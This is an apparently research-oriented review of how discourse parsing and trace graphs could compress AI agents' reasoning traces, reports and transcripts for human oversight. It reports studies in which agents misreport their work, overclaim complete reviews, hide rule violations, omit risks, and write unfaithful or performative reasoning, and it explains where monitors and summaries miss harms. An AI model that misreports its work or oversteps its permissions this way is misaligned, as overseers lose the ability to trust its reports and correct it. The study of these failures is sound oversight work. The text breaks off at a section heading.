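*Why Can't Discourse Parsing Generalize?* (2023) warns that rising scores on newspaper articles from 1989 give a false impression of reliability on other text. Chistova (2025), in *Bridging Discourse Treebanks with a Unified Rhetorical Structure Parser*, measured the drop across 18 treebanks in 11 languages. A parser trained only on the *Wall Street Journal* scored 64.5 for nuclearity on that corpus and averaged 28.8 across all 18. Much of that drop must come from differences in language and annotation rules. A single parser trained on all 18 treebanks averaged 47.3.

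Within English, parsers lose less accuracy when their training texts are varied. When DMRST was trained on GUM's own genres, its nuclearity score was only about six points lower on GUM than on news. The 2023 study also found that diverse training data helped on unfamiliar genres, regardless of the parser's design. Neither English corpus contains agents' reports, so a parser for oversight would probably need some labelled reports to train on.

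Transcripts are harder because several participants take turns and much of what happens is action, not speech. Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT) handles this by using a graph instead of a tree, so one unit can relate to several earlier ones, and by giving events their own units. *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (Tomisaki, Mikami et al., 2026) tests this on Minecraft dialogues in which one player gives building instructions and the other places blocks. Each message is one or more EDUs, and each building action is an event unit. This structure is similar to a user's instructions followed by an agent's tool calls.

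The researchers translated two English dialogue collections into Japanese and trained a parser that adds one unit at a time. Its F-score, weighted by how often each relation occurs, was 0.79 for Minecraft and 0.59 for chat from the board game Catan, almost the same as in English. GPT-5.5, prompted with four example dialogues, reached 0.72 on the Japanese Minecraft data. The trained parser was good at finding results (0.90) and corrections (about 0.75), which an overseer would want. But it found none of the 13 conditions in the Minecraft test set, probably because the training data contained so few.

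The parser also looks back only 15 units, which is enough for these games. In a transcript of several hundred messages, an agent may undo something it did much earlier, and this parser couldn't connect the two. An SDRT graph also doesn't label nuclei, so an overseer would need some other way to rank its units.

### What imperfect structure is good for

*From Context to EDUs* describes a compressor that shortens a language model's input to suit a query. A small model writes the tree as an outline, in which each entry has a level, a title and the range of EDUs it covers. A second model scores the entries, and the program takes the highest-scoring ones until it reaches a length limit. RST inspired the design, but the outline doesn't record nuclei or name relations.

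In tests with models from 2025, the compressed text usually led to better answers than the full text. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, GPT-4.1's score rose from 65.8 to 70.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, adding the compressor to a web-search system raised GPT-5's accuracy from 25.0% to 27.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 26.1% to 30.1%. These gains depended on how well the second model matched entries to the question, not on the outline alone. When the program picked entries at random, the HotpotQA score fell to 56.4, and when it matched keywords, the score was 66.0, about the same as with the full text.

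*Disco-RAG* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes fuller use of RST. The system retrieves ten passages relevant to a question and prompts a language model to draw a tree for each. The model then labels the relations between passages and plans an answer. In the paper's illustration, one passage reports 12% less flu with vitamin D among people with a deficiency in winter, and another reports no overall effect. Without the structure, a system might answer that vitamin D prevents flu in general. The relations help it limit the claim to people with a deficiency in winter.

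Three annotators checked a sample from the test sets and found only 72% of the trees broadly acceptable. Liu and colleagues also report a nuclearity score of 63.1 on the news treebank, which is hard to reconcile with Gessler and Zeldes's study, where much larger prompted models never exceeded 39.3. The trees still seemed to help on Loong, a benchmark of questions about long documents, where a language model graded the answers out of 100.

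| System | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 49.33 |
| Full Disco-RAG | 62.07 |
| Without the trees | 56.22 |
| With some nuclei and satellites altered at random | 55.15 |
| With some relation labels shuffled | 55.48 |

Imperfect trees added nearly six points, but deliberately damaging them brought the score to about a point below the result with no trees. The researchers ran each setting only once, so that one-point gap could be chance.

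In Disco-RAG, the model that writes the answer receives the original passages along with the trees, so it can recover a fact from a clause that the parser wrongly made a satellite. An overseer who reads an extractive summary sees only the top-ranked clauses and can't recover that fact. Given parsers' current accuracy, it would be safer to fold away the lower-ranked clauses than to delete them, and let the overseer open any branch of the tree.

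## Reasoning traces

An overseer may also want to read a model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to diagnose errors in these traces complained of length and repetition, and struggled to connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or branched off. Some read the plan first, others went to the key assumptions, and one looked for mistakes where the model repeated itself.

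A good summary would help these readers, but RST may be the wrong way to make one. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReasoningFlow* that RST doesn't suit reasoning traces, and they propose a different way to map them.

### Two objections to the tree

RST's relations describe what writers do in well-organised texts, such as give evidence or concede a point. Magazine writers rarely check a claim in front of the reader or abandon one approach for another, so RST has no relation for either. An annotator might have to label a correction in a trace as a Contrast, which wouldn't record that the model had withdrawn its first claim.

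The other objection is that a model writes its trace step by step, without planning the order. Lee and colleagues compare this to improvised speech, in which each step can depend only on what came before. A writer who plans and edits can instead put a claim before its grounds, as the billing report does when it opens with "The migration is complete".

This contrast is weaker than it looks. A model also writes its final report one word at a time, although by then the work is finished and the model can organize the report around the result. When a sentence gives a conclusion and then a reason for it, the instructions for dividing traces into steps also keep the two together, so some backward links are lost before anyone draws the graph.

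The objections apply to the standard tree, in which links can't cross, but not to every theory of discourse. Lee and colleagues would have to delete about 42.6% of the links in their graphs to turn them into such trees. However, Tomisaki and colleagues included Correction among their relations for dialogue, and *eRST* extends RST with relations that break the tree.

### A graph that runs forward

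ReasoningFlow treats most sentences as single steps, but splits a sentence whose parts have different functions, such as one containing a value for *x* and then a plan to double-check. The steps are nodes in a graph, connected by labelled edges that each run from an earlier step to a later one. A step can have several incoming and several outgoing edges. Unlike an RST tree, the graph has no equivalent of a nucleus or a satellite.

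Eight labels describe the steps that a model writes, and 14 describe the edges. These are the ones that matter most to an overseer:

| Label | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Step | States what to do next |
| Reasoning | Step | Derives something new from earlier steps |
| Assumption | Step | Supposes something that may be false |
| Reflection | Step | Comments on an earlier step, often with approval or doubt |
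| Conclusion | Step | Proposes an answer |
| infer | Edge | From a premise to its result |
| verify | Edge | From a claim to a plan for checking it |
| positive, uncertain, negative | Edge | From a step to a comment that approves, questions or rejects it |
| support, attack | Edge | From a step to a later one that independently confirms it, or contradicts or corrects it |
| backtrack | Edge | From a plan to an alternative plan |

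For an invented example, suppose that a user gives an agent an email log and asks how many invoices the nightly job sent twice.

| Step | Text | Label | Incoming edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The log shows 120 emails for 100 invoices, each sent once or twice. | Restatement | restate, from the log |
| 2 | So 120 invoices went out twice. | Reasoning | infer, from 1 |
| 3 | Wait, that can't be right. | Reflection | negative, from 2 |
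| 4 | There were only 20 extra emails, so 20 invoices went out twice. | Reasoning | infer, from 1; attack, from 2 |
| 5 | I could confirm this in the billing database with the admin credentials. | Planning | verify, from 4 |
| 6 | But nobody has authorised me to use them. | Reflection | negative, from 5 |
| 7 | Answer: 20 invoices. | Conclusion | infer, from 4 |

Step 2 contains a claim, step 3 expresses doubt about it, and step 4 corrects it. The graph records that step 4 both follows from the log and overturns step 2.

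Four of the researchers annotated 31 traces by hand, two working separately on each. Their agreement, on a chance-corrected scale like Cohen's kappa, was 0.885 for the step labels and 0.919 for the edges. Both scores are high, though the annotators had helped design the scheme and each pair started from the same division into steps.

Language models then annotated 1,260 traces, produced by five models answering the same 252 competition maths problems, science questions and debate topics. The traces contain about 247,700 steps, or nearly 200 each. The automatic labels are less dependable than the human ones. The best F-scores against the hand annotations were 0.865 for steps and 0.646 for edges. The annotation cost about two dollars per trace. None of the tasks required a model to take actions, so the findings may not fully apply to agents.

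### Tracing back from the answer

One simple way to compress a trace is to start at the conclusion in the graph and follow the infer edges backwards. In the example, this gives steps 7, 4 and 1, which are all a reader needs to check the count.

This procedure also avoids a weakness of the RST summaries, which could keep a claim but drop its condition. In a ReasoningFlow graph, the condition is a premise, so the record includes any Assumption that the result depends on. Lee and colleagues left collecting all the premises behind a conclusion to future work, so they don't report how short such records would be.

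Other experiments suggest that compressed traces could be fairly short. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) deleted steps one at a time for as long as a model still gave its original answer from the remaining steps. On average they deleted 46% of the steps, and the answer stayed the same in 86% of cases. GPT-5's solutions to grade-school maths problems shrank from 9.8 steps to 3.8. Even on competition problems, the full traces averaged fewer than 14 steps, so the result may not hold for traces with hundreds. Deletions also counted as successful if they preserved the original answer, whether or not it was right.

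Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, used a graph of premises much like ReasoningFlow's. They removed every step that didn't lead to the answer and had the model answer again from the remaining steps. Accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten model-dataset combinations.

Tracing back from the conclusion should also help an overseer find the errors that matter. Lee and colleagues had a language model judge whether each reasoning step was correct, then followed the edges to see where the errors led. On average, across three reasoning models and two sets of problems, 79.6% of the wrong steps played no part in any conclusion, 6.0% led to a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. A record traced back from the conclusion would contain only the 20.4% of wrong steps that reached it, and about 70% of those led to a wrong answer.

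That calculation assumes that the edges are right. The researchers checked 30 of the unused errors by hand and found that 27 were unused, mostly because the model had changed its approach or corrected itself. In the other three, the graph lacked an edge, and a single missing edge can remove everything behind it from the record. If a tenth of all the supposedly unused errors have the same problem, tracing back would miss about eight errors for every 20 it found, or more than a quarter of those that the answers depended on. Thirty cases are too few to give a precise rate.

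### Doubts and checks along the way

Models check their work throughout a trace. Lee and colleagues counted 19.1 local checks (tests of an intermediate step) and 6.1 checks of the final answer per trace. An overseer who looked for checks only at the end of a trace would miss about three-quarters of them.

The local checks also help somewhat. When a model explicitly corrected a step, 84% of the replacements were right, compared with 64% of the original steps. The replacements were also more likely to contribute to a correct final answer (20% compared with 5%).

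A record traced back from the answer keeps a corrected step but omits the mistake and the doubt that led to the correction. It can also omit successful checks, because a check comes after the claim it tests and the answer may not depend on the check. Suppose the agent in the example had used the admin credentials and again found 20 duplicate invoices. A support edge would run from step 4 to the new result, but the conclusion could still follow from step 4 alone, in which case the record would omit the unauthorised login.

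A reasoning model's doubts about a step are evidence that the step may be wrong. In the maths and science traces, 78.1% of the steps the model commented on favourably were correct, compared with 66.2% of those it was uncertain about and 45.6% of those it rejected. Most of the steps it was uncertain about were still correct, so a doubt is only a reason to check the step more closely, especially when the final answer still depends on it.

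One possible repair is to trace back from the answer and then, for each step in the record, add any doubt, correction or check attached to it. In the example, this would restore the plan to use the credentials, because that plan was a way of checking step 4. The agent's rejection of the plan is one edge further from step 4 and should also be included, or the agent would look worse than it was. The repair would miss a plan that the model had abandoned before reaching any step in the final argument.

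A summary can't recover doubts that the model doesn't write down. *ExpThink* (2026) describes a training method that cut the number of steps in reasoning traces by 63.1% while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.3% to 52.3%. Words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" fell by 78.8%, so they also became rarer per step. These words don't always express real doubt, and losing some of them may simply reflect more efficient reasoning, but an overseer who relied on them to spot doubt would have less evidence.

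Traces can also have the opposite problem, because a model may write steps that don't contribute to its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares the effects of cutting traces off at different points. Cutting at a step that the model seemed to have written after settling on its answer was more likely to preserve or improve the answer than cutting at a comparable step elsewhere. A verify edge shows that the text announces a check, but the check may not have been able to change the result.

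### What influenced the model

Tracing back through the text shows how the steps support the answer, but not which ones caused the model to give it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied the causes in 20 traces that one model wrote for ten difficult maths problems. For each sentence, they had the model continue the trace 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times without it, so that the model wrote a replacement. They ignored cases where the replacement meant much the same as the original, and compared the final answers.

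Sentences in which the model planned or expressed uncertainty, including by backtracking, changed the answers more than sentences in which it calculated or recalled facts. This makes sense because an answer can depend on a calculation that was almost inevitable once the model had chosen its plan. A record made only of premises would include that calculation but omit the choice of plan.

Bogdan and colleagues also measured influence inside the model by stopping it from attending to one sentence and recording how much its word-by-word predictions changed in each later sentence. Lee and colleagues tested whether this measure could predict the edges in their graphs. The measure did not predict them significantly better than a rule that linked each step to the few steps just before it. Lee and colleagues then examined 30 of the strongest causal links that were missing from the graphs. Seven were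 annotation mistakes, and in the other 23 the text connected the two steps only distantly or not at all.

Some of this mismatch may come from the measure. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that the measure tracks changes in the model's predictions at the position of a later sentence, not the effect on the sentence the model actually wrote. The measure also hides only one sentence at a time, so it could underestimate the effect of a fact that appears twice.

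A simpler test also found a mismatch between the argument people read in a trace and the causal links between its sentences. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed single sentences from traces and recorded which later sentences changed. They then showed 80 people a later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four it depended on. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

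In one of these traces, the model works out how far a runner sprints each week and writes that each sprint is 60 metres. Removing a remark about breaking the problem down changed the model's next step, but removing an earlier sentence that gives the distance did not. The model could still find the distance in the question, whereas the remark apparently influenced what kind of step came next. A reader who understood the argument could still have mistaken the sentence with the distance for the cause.

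Liu, Zhang and Lei put numbers on this gap. They measured the total dependence *D*, which is how much better a model predicts its steps and answer when it can see the earlier steps than when it can see only the question. They then divided *D* in two ways:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning | Result for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | *D*₁ / *D* | Share of dependence on earlier text beyond a step's premises | 18% to 26% |
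| Inefficiency | *D*(off-path) / *D* | Share that belongs to steps that don't lead to the answer | 31% to 55% |

Even a complete list of premises would therefore leave about a fifth or a quarter of this model's dependence on its own earlier text unexplained. The researchers also privately told the model that an expert had endorsed a particular answer, and instructed it not to mention this. On the harder maths problems, unfaithfulness at the answer itself rose from 2.9% to 6.2%. An overseer could not be expected to find the endorsement in the trace, and no graph or tree of the text could supply it.

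*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes two links, one between the model's computation and its trace, and one between the trace and whoever monitors it. Mapping the trace's structure with RST helps the monitor understand the trace, but it can't make the trace reflect the computation more faithfully.

### Checking the answer and checking the behaviour

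A correct answer is limited evidence that the reasoning was sound. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tests a model on grade-school maths problems that need increasing numbers of operations. The share of correct answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23.

The flaws may not matter to someone who only wants the answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Twenty-four had a correct answer but at least one false step. In eight of these, the model abandoned the flawed attempt or repaired the mistake, and most of the other errors were side remarks or slips that didn't affect the result. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer.

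Knowing the answer can also distract from the argument. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models look for errors in solutions, with and without the correct answer. Providing the correct answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions that the models flagged by 30 percentage points, but there was no evidence that it helped with the 24 flawed solutions whose answers were right. When seven of the models were given a solution's own wrong answer labelled as correct, the share of these solutions they flagged was 66 points lower than when they were given the true answer. The experiment didn't test human overseers, but they too might do better to judge the argument before they learn whether the answer is right.

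An overseer checking how the model behaved asks instead whether it considered a forbidden shortcut and, if so, why it stopped, and whether it noticed that it lacked permission. Steps 7, 4 and 1 of the invoice trace establish that 20 invoices went out twice, but they don't answer these questions. Steps 5 and 6 aren't needed for the count, but someone deciding whether to trust the agent with more access would want to read them first.

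For that purpose, selecting steps by their labels makes more sense than selecting them by their connection to the answer. Keeping only Planning and Reflection steps would reduce the example to the doubt about the first count, the idea of using the credentials and the decision against it. Lee and colleagues note that some uses of their scheme need only the step labels, which language models also annotate more accurately than the edges. An overseer could then use the edges to find which claim or plan each comment was about.

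The labels describe a step's function, though, not its topic. The planning label covers both a proposal to use someone else's credentials and a proposal to calculate a numerator. In a trace of several hundred steps, the overseer would still have to choose topics to search the plans for, such as permissions or tests, as they would with fact extraction. The overseer also cannot confirm from the trace that the agent left the credentials alone after deciding not to use them. That requires a record of the agent's actions.

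## What agents' final reports leave out

The invented billing agent mentioned the disabled tests and the admin credentials, so a better ranking could have put both into the summary, but no ranking can recover a fact that the agent never wrote down. Several studies from 2026 compare agents' final reports with records of what the agents did and find that the reports omit a great deal. Much of this would not interest an overseer, so the kind of information omitted matters more than the amount.

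### How much of the work a report covers

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They had a language model list the claims in each final report, matched each claim to at most one action in the log, such as reading a file or running a command, and counted the actions left over. Across 5,115 sessions, reports referred to 9.4% of the actions on average. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims.

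Those medians explain most of the 9.4% figure. Because a claim can match only one action, a report with four claims about 59 actions can't score above 7%. Agents also open many files just to find the right one, and few users want a list of them. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher. The 9.4% mainly measures brevity, and on its own gives an overseer little reason for alarm.

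A more worrying result comes from 2,327 sessions in which the researchers could compare the report with both the log and the plan the agent had stated earlier. When an agent had kept to its plan, its report tended to resemble the log. The further it had departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead (a rank correlation of 0.55). The researchers can't tell why from these data. But a discourse tree of such a report would rank what the agent had planned, and the change of course might not appear in it at all.

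In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured lost information instead of skipped actions. Their agents worked on 37 real software bugs in four stages: investigating, writing a fix, testing it and assessing the remaining risks. After each stage, a language model extracted facts from the full record and wrote questions about the ones it rated useful to a user. The researchers then had a model answer the same 4,799 questions from different parts of the record.

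| What the model could read | Average length in characters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The latest report | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Reports and the agent's running commentary | 7,533 | 54.5% |
| The same, with the headers of its tool calls | 13,065 | 63.9% |
| Everything the terminal displayed | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| The full record without the agent's reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
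| The full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The gap between the reports and the full record was 40.7 points. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly, so they still had the information. Even for the 30 bugs that the agents verifiably fixed, the gap was 34.8 points at the last stage.

Some loss is inevitable because the reports are a twenty-fifth as long as the record. To see how much came from the agents' choices, the researchers had a model with access to the full record rewrite the reports at about the same total length. Accuracy rose by about eight points, so at least that much of the loss came from what the agents included and how they worded it.

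### Omissions that would change a decision

Two cases from the same study show a harmless omission and a serious one. An agent working on the testing tool pytest temporarily reverted its own changes to run a comparison, hit a shell error before any test ran, restored the changes from backups and tried again. It reported only the eventual result, which is probably all that someone approving the fix needs. Another agent, working on the web framework Django, found a compatibility risk. On sites with certain custom user models, someone who changed their password and then opened the site on a second device could get a server error instead of being logged out. The agent never conveyed this risk in its reports, though knowing about it might well stop a careful overseer from approving the change.

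To estimate how much of the gap is of the second kind, Xu and colleagues asked two models which of 200 sampled questions concerned facts that would help a supervisor. On the 125 scored questions that both models said did, accuracy was 55.3% using the reports and 91.4% using the full record. This gap is nearly as large as the gap for the whole sample, so the agents were not much better at reporting helpful facts than other facts.

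The researchers also had a model act as the supervisor and write the agent's next instruction. Giving the model a fact that the reports had not conveyed changed the instruction 18.9 points more often than giving it one it already had. This comes close to Sparck Jones's test of whether readers of a summary make the same decisions as readers of the source. But no human supervisor took part, and the evidence that the changed instructions used the new fact was limited.

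Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested for an omission that more clearly matters. They asked agents to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to explain how they had scoped the review. A file counted as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The table shows how the agents reported those incomplete runs, for three of the 12 models and overall.

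| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Didn't disclose it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

The researchers call both silence and a false claim misleading. Together they account for 59% (Claude Opus 5) to 96% (GPT-5.6-luna) of a model's incomplete runs. Silence is misleading even in a brief report, because the user had asked about scope and one sentence would have been enough to answer.

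Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, such as code that stored full payment-card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted a gap missed more (76.8%), partly because many of these runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to find. But their users knew that the review was incomplete. The researchers designed the five scenarios to be demanding, so these rates probably don't apply to ordinary tasks.

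Agents failed to report a defect about 17% of the time even when all the evidence for it had appeared in their tool results. When reviewing a faulty proof, some agents restated the bad step in its correct form and then certified the proof, so a reader of the report would see a valid argument that isn't in the file.

In a separate experiment with six models, requiring agents to share the work with subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%, but the total number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183.

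An overseer would also nearly always want to know if an agent broke a rule. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule, such as one requiring two signatures on a payment. A language model sorted the final reports from 178 runs in which the agent broke the rule after being told to keep going until the task was done. In 60 reports the agent falsely claimed to have complied, and in 49 it described what it had done without calling it a violation. It disclosed the violation in 67, usually with a justification, and left it out entirely in only two.

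Complete omission was therefore rare, and many reports contained something a knowledgeable reader could use. One agent had released a research grant through an exception meant only for payments that a bank had returned. It reported using "the on-account disbursement method as per the documentation". An overseer who knew the rule could catch this if the summary kept the name of the method.

Agents sometimes mention a risk in the transcript but not in the final report. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) covers 62 trials in which an agent ran code from a planted file that had taken the place of a genuine software module. Agents expressed awareness of a risk somewhere in the transcript in 46 trials but mentioned the security issue in only 13 of the final reports, so at least 33 reports left out a danger the agent had written about.

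One study found a lower rate. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran small open models on database tasks that contained hazards. At least 4% of the reports that agents wrote after causing damage missed or denied the change. The true rate may be higher, since the scoring failed to catch some misleading reports. The trials lasted at most 15 turns, so the agents perhaps had less to omit. In 17% of the trials with damage, the agent ran out of turns before it reported anything.

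### False claims at the top of the tree

An agent can also mislead by claiming too much. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the preceding records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. They separately classified the errors in 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them.

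| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", when the agent had pushed its work to the wrong branch |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Fourteen pending to-do items, when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A possible cause of missing sound, presented as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A new version "deployed and healthy", when the health check was of the old one |

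The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. The shares include only errors that users noticed, so subtler errors may be more common than the table suggests.

A discourse ranking would often place these claims first. "Done" is likely to be the nucleus of a whole report, and nothing in the ranking would show that it is false. Keeping qualifiers with their claims wouldn't help either. In about a fifth of the 339 claims, the agent promised something that its work didn't deliver under some relevant condition. For example, one agent raised the default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings, but the search page still requested only 100. The agent hadn't mentioned this condition, so the report had no Condition satellite to keep.

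The same claims can mislead model reviewers. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared the closing messages of customer-service agents with the state of the database. In 35.6% of failed tasks, the agent had claimed success, for instance by announcing a refund that didn't exist. Five models from 2024 and 2025 judged whether tasks had succeeded, and the best result was 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confident closing language made the judges more likely to accept a task as complete, whether or not it was. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents controlling robots also claimed success in 15% to 34% of their failed attempts, depending on the model and software.

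Yang and colleagues had better results by checking one claim at a time. Their detector uses a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, to compare each claim with the record, guided by the error categories. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of those it flagged were unfaithful. But this kind of detector checks only the claims in the report, so it misses a skipped check that the report never mentions. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out.

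### Compressing the report or the transcript

The agent has already done most of the compression by the time an overseer opens its final report. In Xu and colleagues' study, the latest report averaged about 1.5% of the length of the full record, or roughly 400 words, which takes less than two minutes to read. Halving it with a discourse ranking would save under a minute.

Even a perfect ranking would often select too little detail. Two people examined 195 facts that the reports in that study failed to convey. By their estimates, 55% to 59% of the lost information concerned things that the reports mentioned without enough detail to answer the question. For example, one agent wrote that it tested its work with a fake database program, but didn't identify the two scripts it created or explain what each one did. An extractive summary that included this mention couldn't add the missing explanation.

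A ranking of the report's units may be more useful as a list of claims to check. The promoted units show which claims the agent's case depends on, and the overseer can look for matching evidence in the transcript. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give the example of an agent that reported "All tests pass" after only searching the test files. Anyone who looked for a test run would have found none. This check can expose false claims, but it doesn't direct the overseer to facts the report omits.

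The transcript contains many of the omitted facts, but most of it lacks the structure that RST describes. Five hundred lines of build output have no main point, and the one line that matters may look like the rest. Agents don't arrange their commands for a reader either. A command that deletes a table and one that lists its columns can each take one line, and neither is a satellite of the other. An analyst could label each output as the result of its command, but that wouldn't show which commands deserve attention.

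The agent's prose has an author's hierarchy but contains only part of the information. In Xu and colleagues' table, adding the running commentary to the reports raised accuracy by only 2.5 points. Adding the tool-call headers raised it by another 9.4, and much of the remaining improvement came with the tool outputs. An RST tree built only from the commentary and reports would leave out most of what the overseer could learn from the transcript.

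A tree built from the agent's plan, with each action attached to the step it was meant to carry out, would be only a partial substitute. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could recover both a plan and a log from only 2,646 of 5,851 sessions, and in those the agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. The tree would also have no natural place for an unplanned action, such as switching to someone else's credentials after an access error. Whoever compresses the transcript has to judge how important that action is, because the agent's text doesn't make it clear.

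## Records of transcripts written for checking

When an agent's text doesn't show which of its actions matter, whoever compresses the transcript can start from the checks an overseer is likely to make. Anthropic did this in 2025 to find misuse of one of its products, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University did it in 2026 for rules that nobody had written yet. In both cases a second model writes new text about the transcript, which loses the main safeguard of an extractive summary, that every word comes from the source.

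### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024 Anthropic gave its model Claude the ability to operate a computer. This created a monitoring problem, because sessions that look harmless one at a time can add up to something harmful. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or may be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores each interaction separately will have difficulty distinguishing these cases, and it covers only the harms it was trained to find.

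*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic summarized computer-use interactions in two stages. A model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens. Each summary follows a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the language used. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, so the model can write a report on them, usually about one user. The report breaks down the types of usage, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.

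The prompt also defines several tiers of harm, and the tier the model assigns helps determine which reports humans review. As with fact extraction, someone has to choose the questions beforehand. To reduce the risk of missing something unforeseen, the prompt includes an instruction to flag any other plainly harmful usage. The system flagged some attempts to buy dangerous materials that the definitions hadn't covered.

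A reviewer first reads the report on the user. If it suggests a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample is important because the model chooses the citations, and if it misunderstood the user, it might cite only the interactions that fit its mistake.

Anthropic's staff compared the individual summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough for deciding about harm and 98% complete enough, including those with minor deficiencies. The model was the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. They show that a summary for a known purpose could be quite dependable even then. But small error rates add up when a second summary depends on hundreds of first ones. At these rates, a report on 200 interactions would draw on about eight inaccurate summaries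 and four incomplete ones.

The review process was also better at catching false alarms than missed harms, because staff went back to the original interactions when a report suggested a violation. If a report wrongly made a user look innocent, the review would normally have ended there.

### Ledgers written before the rules

Anthropic's summariser had at least a rough list of harms to look for. An organisation may also need to check old transcripts against a rule adopted later, perhaps after an incident. Having a model reread every transcript for each new rule is expensive. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) have a model read each transcript only once.

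A writer model turns the transcript into a ledger without seeing any rules. Later, a reader model receives the ledger and one rule, but not the transcript. It decides whether the agent broke the rule and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The writer is instructed to record facts and leave out judgements, so that the reader can't copy a verdict written before the rule existed.

The researchers tried two forms of ledger. The structured ledger has seven sections:

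- a summary of the request and of what the agent did
- relevant facts about the environment
- actions that changed something, with their targets, details and results
- a comparison of the identifiers in those actions, such as email addresses, with identifiers from earlier in the transcript
- a match between the people or things the user asked about and those the agent acted on
- a count of operations
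- the user's explicit constraints

The narrative ledger is a chronological account in ordinary prose. Its prompt requires every action with its "arguments, identifiers, targets, amounts, and outcomes", in about 1,100 tokens. The same small open model, Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters, wrote and read both forms.

The test used 900 transcripts from three collections:

| Collection | Transcripts | Median length in tokens | Agents' work |
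|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 300 | 27,800 | Email, bookings, spreadsheets and similar tasks; in half, the agent also completed a hidden side task |
| τ-bench | 300 | 3,600 | Customer service for an airline and a shop |
| τ²-bench | 300 | 3,700 | Telecom support, in which the customer also uses tools |

The rules were of four types:

| Type | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | No completed purchases, with a list of the tools that make them | Whether the record keeps the action |
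| Paraphrase | The same rule without the tool names | Whether the reader recognises the action from a description |
| Combined facts | No email to an address that the user never mentioned | Whether the record allows an action to be compared with the request or with other actions |
| Contrasting pair | A spending limit one cent above or below the largest payment | Whether the reader follows the exact rule or only a general suspicion |

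A script computed the correct answers from the tool results, so they don't depend on any model's judgement. The researchers grouped the first three types by collection. τ²-bench had too few violations to support any rules that combine facts, which left eight sets of rules.

### Reading the ledger or rereading the transcript

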